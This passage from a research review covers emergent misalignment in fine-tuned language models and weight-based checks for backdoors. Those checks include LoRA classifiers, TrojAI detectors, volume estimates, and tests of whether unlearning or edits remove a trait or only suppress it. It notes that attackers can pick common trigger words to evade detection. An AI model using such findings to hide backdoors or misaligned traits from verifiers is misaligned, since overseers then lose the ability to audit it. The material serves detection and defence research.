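All of this evidence comes from one model, in which the original control result did not replicate. Nadaf's own fine-tunes on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, when insecure code pushed the weights slightly more towards misaligned answers than the educational version did. That difference was about 7% of the push that both datasets shared, and ordinary chat data pushed in that direction more strongly than insecure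 code did.

### Why the same projection fails in the weights

A small network shows how removing a subspace from the activations can prevent misalignment while removing it from the gradients does nothing. Let p be the persona direction and q a direction perpendicular to it. Suppose an early layer outputs h = Wx, and an existing later layer adds c(q·h)p. Any early-layer output along q then produces activity along p.

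Training can now activate the persona by adding qaᵀ to W. This change has no component along p (pᵀqaᵀ = 0), so a filter that removes p from the gradient doesn't block it, but activity along p still rises by c(a·x). Removing p from the activations after the later layer blocks this route and every other route that leads to p at that point.

Nadaf also trained a different set of weights in each of the two experiments, so they are not perfectly matched. But an indirect route like this would explain the result, and it fits the near-perpendicular vectors that Soligo and colleagues found.

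It would also explain why three weight edits after training failed. One edit used task arithmetic to subtract the persona part of the weight difference, but that part made up only 0.3% of the difference. After another edit, the misalignment was as easy to bring back as before. All three edits translated the activation subspace into weights in the same simple way, and Nadaf notes that the resulting weight directions overlap with the misalignment direction only about as much as expected by chance. The failures are therefore evidence against this translation rather than against weight edits in general.

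### Looking for misalignment directly in the weights

Nadaf also built a subspace from the weight differences of three misaligned models. Preventing a new fine-tune from changing the weights within that subspace reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as the same restriction on a random subspace. But the share of misaligned answers the model gave fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The restriction also badly weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character on request.

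The total curvature in this weight subspace was 6.92 times that in a random one, and it was concentrated in fewer directions. Nadaf also looked for flat directions, along which the weights could drift towards misalignment with almost no increase in loss, and found none. The loss grew with the square of the distance, as it normally does near a minimum and as it did in the random subspace.

These curvature figures are for a different subspace from the persona subspace found before fine-tuning. Nadaf suggests that the two subspaces are aspects of one structure but did not measure their overlap. It is also unclear whether the high curvature is related to misalignment, because training may generally move weights in high-curvature directions. Building the same kind of subspace from harmless fine-tunes would test this, but Nadaf has not done so.

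Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, had more success with individual weights. For each weight w, they calculated

w × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting w to zero changes L by roughly minus this amount, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that supports the answer. They deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. Deleting about one weight in 100,000, or even half as many, greatly reduced the models' compliance with harmful requests under several attacks. Deleting random weights of similar size did not.

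To study emergent misalignment, the researchers scored the weights on answers from a model that had already learned the narrow harmful task. They then deleted the selected weights from the original model and fine-tuned it. It still learned the narrow task but became less misaligned elsewhere. In most cases, weights chosen using one kind of harmful data also reduced the misalignment caused by another. This is the best evidence here that broad misalignment depends partly on weights that the narrow behaviour doesn't need. The method requires training a misaligned model first. In the experiments on harmful requests, the deletions also made models refuse some harmless financial questions, and a little harmful fine-tuning largely restored compliance with harmful requests.

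Chen and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the narrower safety basin they found for insecure code. But they measured refusals of harmful requests, and Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals. A misaligned model may give harmful answers to innocent questions and still refuse harmful requests.

### Is there a narrower solution that fits as well?

If the narrow and broad solutions fit the data equally well, a different training run might find the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by varying the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over time. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, with several schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it or cycled it up and down.

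They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a higher alignment score than the other. The table shows the largest difference in alignment score among these pairs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment | 24 | 16.1 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 |
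| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 |
| Questions about harm | 24 | 14.4 |
| Questions about harm | 320 | 1.5 |

The apparent advantages shrank as the number of questions grew, so most of the large advantages were probably noise. Runs that fitted the training data better were generally less aligned. The search therefore found no solution that fitted the training data equally well but was clearly better aligned.

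However, the search covered only one model and one dataset, and used only LoRA. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same minimum. They did not compare the runs' weights or measure barriers between them, so the experiment can't rule out a narrow solution.

The training method made a much bigger difference in another experiment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and, separately, by updating all its weights. The LoRA model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. Low-rank LoRA moved the activations towards a persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it.

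Drake and Eberstadt describe the persona as a shortcut for reducing the loss. When training can change the weights in only a few directions, a general change of character may be an efficient way to produce insecure code. When training can change them in more directions, the model can learn to write insecure code without that change of character. On this account, training can reach both ends of the line in the two-weight model, and the training method affects where a run stops.

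The greater freedom of full fine-tuning did not help with bad medical advice, where about 24% of answers were misaligned. Steering the activations away from the persona direction during this training raised the figure to about 50%, but steering in random directions did not raise it. This looks like the opposite of Nadaf's result, though Nadaf set the persona component to zero, whereas Drake and Eberstadt pushed it below zero. Training may have compensated by pushing the other way, and that change would remain in the weights after the steering stopped. So a direction can clearly affect misalignment and still be a bad basis for a defence.

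### Realignment and the length of answers

If misaligned models occupied their own region, moving a model across that region's border might be harder in one direction than the other. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed at first to find such an asymmetry. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned despite the second round of risky training.

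The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky training did misalign the model again, so the apparent one-way border came from the data. In their abstract, they attribute the rapid realignment itself to answer length, but their experiments mainly show that the model's later resistance to misalignment depended on length.

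Rao and colleagues also tracked the direction in which the adapter weights were moving. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn to the start of misalignment, but in these runs a turn was not a useful warning sign. A turn at around step 200 of the first round did not coincide with a change in behaviour, and later rounds had many peaks and troughs whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

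### How much depends on the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that there is a general misalignment direction. They argue instead that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They used each original model's activations to measure how far 822 prompts were from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They calculated these correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each model, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well.

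The same training content caused about half as much misalignment on average when it was written as code instead of advice or ordinary chat. The misalignment directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a cosine of −0.04. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

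These results limit what we can conclude from Soligo and colleagues' transfer experiment. It used only advice datasets, so part of the direction those models share may reflect the format of the data. However, Li and colleagues tested only one pair of datasets in one model. Their result rules out a single direction that works everywhere, but two fine-tunes could still share part of a larger subspace.

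Li and colleagues also argue against the persona explanation, because models prompted to act evil showed no consistent relation between distance and harmfulness. The correlation averaged −0.08 but varied widely between models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, it was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the two conditions were indistinguishable by this measure in that model.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated what a prompt is about from what it asks the model to do. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and fine-tuned models on harmful data for each combination. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine was therefore more likely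 to misbehave when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical texts.

The same pattern appeared in an artificial language that allowed exact control over the similarity of tasks and subjects. Realignment was less selective. Aligned data from most of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

A single misalignment rate can also hide differences in behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates often had very different profiles.

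### A region, a direction or a new use of existing structure

The case for a separate region is weak. Betley and colleagues report that misalignment emerges gradually during training and that a small amount of aligned data can reverse it. The misaligned models also behave too differently from one another to look like copies of one state. They do not seem simply to return to the state before safety training either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared alignment scores question by question and found average correlations of only about 0.3 between misaligned models and the pretrained model. But none of these experiments measured the loss along a path between an aligned model and a misaligned one, so they provide no direct evidence about loss barriers.

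The claim that misalignment has a direction in weight space has more support, as long as that direction need not be unique. A single rank-1 adapter can cause broad misalignment, and Orgad and colleagues reduced broad misalignment by deleting selected weights. But if the weight differences from separate fine-tunes mostly pointed the same way, adding them should strengthen their shared effect. When Nadaf added four of these differences, the sum raised the probability of misaligned answers less than each of three did alone. The effect of each difference levels off quickly, which may explain why the combined effect was not four times as large, but not why it was smaller than most of the individual effects.

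The evidence best fits the view that fine-tuning makes new use of structure already in the model. Nadaf found the persona subspace in the model before fine-tuning and could produce misalignment by adding it to that model's activations. This view also better explains the control with educational code, because the stated purpose changes what kind of author would write such code. It also better explains a result from Betley and colleagues on base models trained on insecure code. They measured 58.2% misalignment when the chat format presented the model as an assistant, but 5.6% when it presented the model as a second user.

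The outcome depends heavily on the format of the data, the task and the training method, so "existing structure" should not be taken to mean a single switch for an evil persona. The existence of such structure also doesn't settle whether the narrow and broad solutions are separable. Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA and fully fine-tuned models would suit a test of this, because they started from the same weights and learned from the same insecure code but differ in how far the misalignment spread. The test could measure the insecure-code loss along the straight line between one model of each kind and compare any barrier with those between repeated runs of the same method.

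## Checking a model by its weights

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually doesn't know whether it was trained on harmful data, but does have the weights. A verifier could use the weights to flag a suspicious model by comparing it with trusted ones, to certify that a region of weight space is safe, or to confirm that a developer has removed a trait and not merely suppressed it. The evidence is much stronger for flagging than for the other two uses.

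### Reading a weight difference

If the base model is public, the verifier can compute the difference between its weights and the fine-tuned model's. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 strongest output directions of this difference for each of two matrices in every layer. They expect these directions to correspond to the behaviours that fine-tuning added. While the model processes ordinary conversations, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They flag any input that produces a similarity outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

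If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low for a given direction is 2/n. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% takes about 256,000 ordinary inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of the responses to triggered prompts and fewer than 1% of ordinary responses. In the ninth, it caught only 67% of the triggered responses. They suspect this was because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations. Other trigger words gave a much better result, but an attacker could choose common ones on purpose.

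These rates apply to individual inputs rather than whole models. The method can't flag a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, so it can't clear a model in advance. It can still help with an open-ended audit. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and looked at the most extreme ones along each direction. Several of Qwen's directions concerned emojis, and in a follow-up test Qwen used them in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. However, no direction in OLMo matched political content, which made up roughly 2% to 4% of its fine-tuning data. That content may have had little effect on the model's behaviour.

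### Classifiers trained on tampered models

A verifier can also train a classifier on the weights of models known to be clean or tampered with. This is the "label from the weights" sense of separability.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe each LoRA adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices in one layer. One of the five is the share of the total strength carried by the strongest singular direction. A typical backdoor is a simple rule, such as answering "HACKED" whenever the text contains "cf", so they expected it to concentrate the weight change in a few directions. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the researchers could often tell what the attack was from the strongest direction, because a word like "HACK" ranked about fifth on average among the words that direction promoted.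 With 1% poisoned, such words rarely ranked in the top 20.

For each of three model families, a classifier trained on 500 adapters made no mistakes on a test set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned ones. But a detector that wrongly flags nearly 6% of clean adapters would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 50 of them. The poisoned test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, and the attackers had made no effort to avoid detection.

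*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such classifiers handle unfamiliar cases. Its classifiers used similar statistics from every attention head in every layer and were trained on PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters first built for an earlier detector, *PEFTGuard* (2024). The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one.

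| What the classifier had not seen in training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Only the individual adapters | 0.999 |
| The attack (average of four attacks on news classifiers) | 0.943 |
| The attack (one on an instruction-following model) | 0.635 |
| The adapter type (DoRA or LoRA+) | 1.000 |
| The adapter type (AdaLoRA) | 0.263 |

An AUC of 0.263 is worse than guessing, so the classifier mostly ranked clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. It had evidently learned what a backdoor looks like in the other adapter types, which allocate rank differently from AdaLoRA. A five-number version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method averaged 0.468 on the four unseen news attacks, which is no better than chance.

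The longest series of tests comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a linear classifier that detects backdoors from individual weights. Its AUC was 0.99 in one image recognition round but 0.52 in an object detection round, where the best other method reached 0.93. Weight analysis worked much better on small models than on large ones. Trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

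The order of the neurons mattered here too. For traffic-sign classifiers trained from separate random weights, the linear classifier's AUC was 0.44. Sorting the numbers in each weight matrix, which discards their positions, raised it to 0.90. For image models that started from pretrained weights, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. Positions are mostly noise when models start from different random weights, but they carry information when models share a starting point. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) plots the overall size of the weights for clean and poisoned models from one TrojAI round, and the two groups overlap so much that size distinguishes them no better than chance.

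Reese and colleagues also describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that models develop by learning shortcuts from ordinary data. These are a problem for using the classifiers to find shortcut solutions. A model is labelled "clean" in the training set if nobody tampered with it, but it may still rely on natural shortcuts, which the classifier would then learn to treat as normal.

Checking weights also has a theoretical limit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can tamper with some models in ways that no efficient inspection will find.

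### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if bad models are rare. Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models and one in 1,000 is bad. A detector that catches 99% of bad models and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will flag 99 of the 100 bad models and 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so only about 9% of its 1,098 flags will be correct. If one model in ten were bad, about 92% of its flags would be correct.

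Only one of the 98,902 unflagged models would be bad. Passing the check adds little reassurance, though, because a random model already had a 99.9% chance of being good before the check.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 98 bad models and 10 good ones flagged, so 91% of the flags would be right. Two classifiers that read the same weights might both misclassify the same unusual adapter. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models by their weights and then using trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. Trigger inversion is more likely to give independent errors and can also produce the trigger as evidence.

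The verifier also has to choose a threshold without knowing how many models are bad. Pitzalis and colleagues report 97.9% accuracy on familiar kinds of adapter, but they set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test. They note that anyone using the method in practice would have to calibrate the threshold without that number.

### Certifying a region

Flagging suspect models can be useful despite some errors, but a certificate has to hold for every model in the region it covers. A low-loss path from a trusted model to a suspect one doesn't certify the suspect model, because Nguyen's theorem shows that such paths connect solutions in wide networks whatever rules those solutions follow. Even two models with no loss barrier on the straight line between them may behave differently.

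One could require more than low training loss along the path. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) adds a requirement for models trained to forget part of their training data. It looks for curves along which the loss stays low on the data the model should keep and high on the data it should forget. This defines a connected set of good models better than low training loss alone. But a verifier who has both kinds of data can test the suspect model on them directly, and the path adds nothing to the result.

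A limit on distance in weight space certifies a region, but the limit Chen, Wei and colleagues calculated for Qwen2.5-7B was too small to allow even gentle fine-tuning on harmless data.

### How much room a solution takes up

We can also ask how much of weight space behaves like a given model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure how far the trained weights can move in random directions before the model's outputs change by a fixed small amount. From these distances, they estimate the probability that randomly initialized weights would land in the surrounding region. For a language model with 31 million weights, the probability was about one in 10^360,000,000.

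The negative logarithm of this probability measures how much information it takes to specify the model's behaviour. A small volume therefore suggests complicated behaviour, which might include something the model doesn't show in ordinary use.

One experiment supports this idea. Scherlis and Belrose trained two small image classifiers, and also trained one of them to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the "poisoned" network generalised worse and had a smaller volume. Its volume was smaller even when the researchers measured it only on training images where the two networks behaved alike. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates can eventually reveal backdoors or scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. They have not tested this, and their poisoned network had no backdoor.

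The volume of a region is very hard to estimate accurately. In a space with n dimensions, each direction contributes in proportion to how far the region extends in that direction, raised to the power n. With a million weights, a direction in which the region extends only 1% farther contributes about 10^4,321 times as much. A few rare directions therefore account for nearly all of the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flat directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true value.

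A backdoor might also be too small to notice. The estimate for the 31-million-weight model corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. If a backdoor took 10,000 bits to describe, it would change that total by less than one part in 100,000.

Many shortcuts should not reduce the volume. In the two-weight model, the intended rule and the shortcut are mirror images, so they have the same volume. A network that relies on a very simple cue, such as the planted box, may well have a larger volume than one that follows the intended rule. Volume also shrinks during ordinary training, and the poisoned network had the larger volume until about step 30,000. A verifier would therefore need a reference model trained in nearly the same way, and even then a small volume would suggest only that the suspect model is more complicated.

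### Moving to a model that is easier to check

If a model is hard to understand, an equally good one nearby may be easier. A Rashomon set is the set of models that fit the data about equally well. In large networks, this set may form a connected ridge through weight space. The "Rashomon ridge" proposal, from 2022, is to move along the ridge to a model that people can interpret.

One version searches the ridge for a point where all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, so that deleting the neuron leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Repeating the search gives smaller and smaller networks, until no more neurons can be removed. Directions in which the second derivative of the loss is zero may run along the ridge, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, x⁴ has a second derivative of zero at x = 0 but still rises on both sides.

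The ridge may not be connected if the network has little spare capacity for its task, as in the examples with two ReLU neurons. A network with few neurons can still be hard to understand.

A more basic problem for verification is that the readable model may follow a different rule from the original. The zero-loss line in the two-weight model is a Rashomon ridge, and it contains both the intended rule and the shortcut. Someone who starts at the shortcut and moves to a simple, readable model might arrive at the intended rule. An explanation of the new model would then be wrong for the one under inspection. The proposal makes more sense as a way to replace a model, because a developer could deploy the readable one. Even then, checking that it matches the original on the training data would not show that it behaves the same on other inputs.

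### Removed or suppressed

After a repair, a verifier may want to know whether the trait could return. Researchers have studied this question most in unlearning, where developers train a model to forget dangerous or private information. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tried to recover facts that models had learned in pretraining and then supposedly forgotten. Whenever the unlearning had left other abilities intact, the attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy.

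The weight difference alone can undo some unlearning. Zhong and Raghunathan used its strongest directions to steer a model that had unlearned hazardous biology, and restored 77% of the model's original performance on the subject. The unlearning had mostly blocked access to the knowledge rather than removing it.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, try to predict from the weights whether knowledge will return. They run the original model on a few examples of what it should forget and what it should keep, and record how active each input to a layer is on both sets. A weight W with average input activity f on the forgotten examples and r on the others gets two importance scores:

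forget importance = |W| × f/r, and keep importance = |W| × r/f.

They then compute the cosine between the squared weight changes and the forget importances, and subtract the cosine between the squared changes and the keep importances. A high result means unlearning changed mainly the weights that matter for the forgotten material. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so if those weights receive almost no input from other data, retraining on other data can hardly move them back.

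The table shows results for a Llama model with a billion weights that was made to forget facts about invented authors. "Recall" measures how much of the forgotten text the model can reproduce. The rise is an average over three kinds of retraining.

| Model | Distance moved | Alignment score | Recall after unlearning | Rise after retraining | General ability after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
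| Never saw the facts | – | – | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.596 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.420 | 0.561 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.124 | 0.079 | 0.486 |
| Their own pruning method | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.055 | 0.029 | 0.384 |

NPO and RMU, two methods that retrain the model, moved the weights almost equally far, but much more knowledge returned after RMU. Across 30 unlearned models, the amount of knowledge that returned had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the alignment score and −0.36 with the distance the weights moved. Without the models made with the paper's own pruning method, the correlation was −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for distance.

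The score mostly separates targeted edits from diffuse ones. It ranks NPO and RMU in the wrong order, and Chen, Hsieh and colleagues say it distinguishes only coarsely between diffuse methods. It also requires samples of the forgotten material, so it can't be computed from the weights alone. Their own pruning method came closest to the model that had never seen the facts, but it reduced general ability the most.

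The reconstitution test that Nadaf published in July 2026 applies the same question to emergent misalignment. The aim was to delete the persona subspace from a misaligned model by editing its weights:

1. Nadaf removed the persona directions from the matrices that write to the model's activations.
2. The next step was to inject growing doses of persona activity into the edited model and record the dose at which its preference for misaligned answers began to rise. If the edit had truly removed the trait, this should take a larger dose, and the preference should then rise more slowly.
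3. Finally, Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model.

The preference began to rise at a dose of 0.15, the same as without the edit, and if anything it rose faster. A matched random injection did not have this effect. About 97% of the newly extracted persona directions lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

The matching dose is less surprising than it sounds, because injection bypasses the edited weights. Suppose a layer outputs h = Wx, and a later layer turns activity along a unit direction p into a harmful signal of strength c(p·h). Clearing p from W makes this signal zero for every input. If we then add αp to h, the signal becomes cα, and the same dose would have added cα before the edit. So the dose test mainly shows that later parts of the model still respond to the persona.

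The new extraction is stronger evidence of suppression because the edited model could still produce persona activity itself when prompted to. The edited model's preference for misaligned answers also rose past the threshold when Nadaf added a trigger prompt, though Nadaf measured this only once. As with Nadaf's other failed edits, a better translation of the activation directions into weights might still work.

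Nadaf did not try to bring the trait back by retraining, which is how it would probably return in practice. Min and colleagues did this for backdoors, using control networks that had never had the backdoor. The first row of the unlearning table is the same kind of control. A convincing test of removal would retrain both the repaired model and one that never had the trait, and check that they take equally long to learn it. Researchers can do this when they planted the trait themselves, but a developer whose model picked up a shortcut in ordinary training may have no model without the shortcut for comparison.
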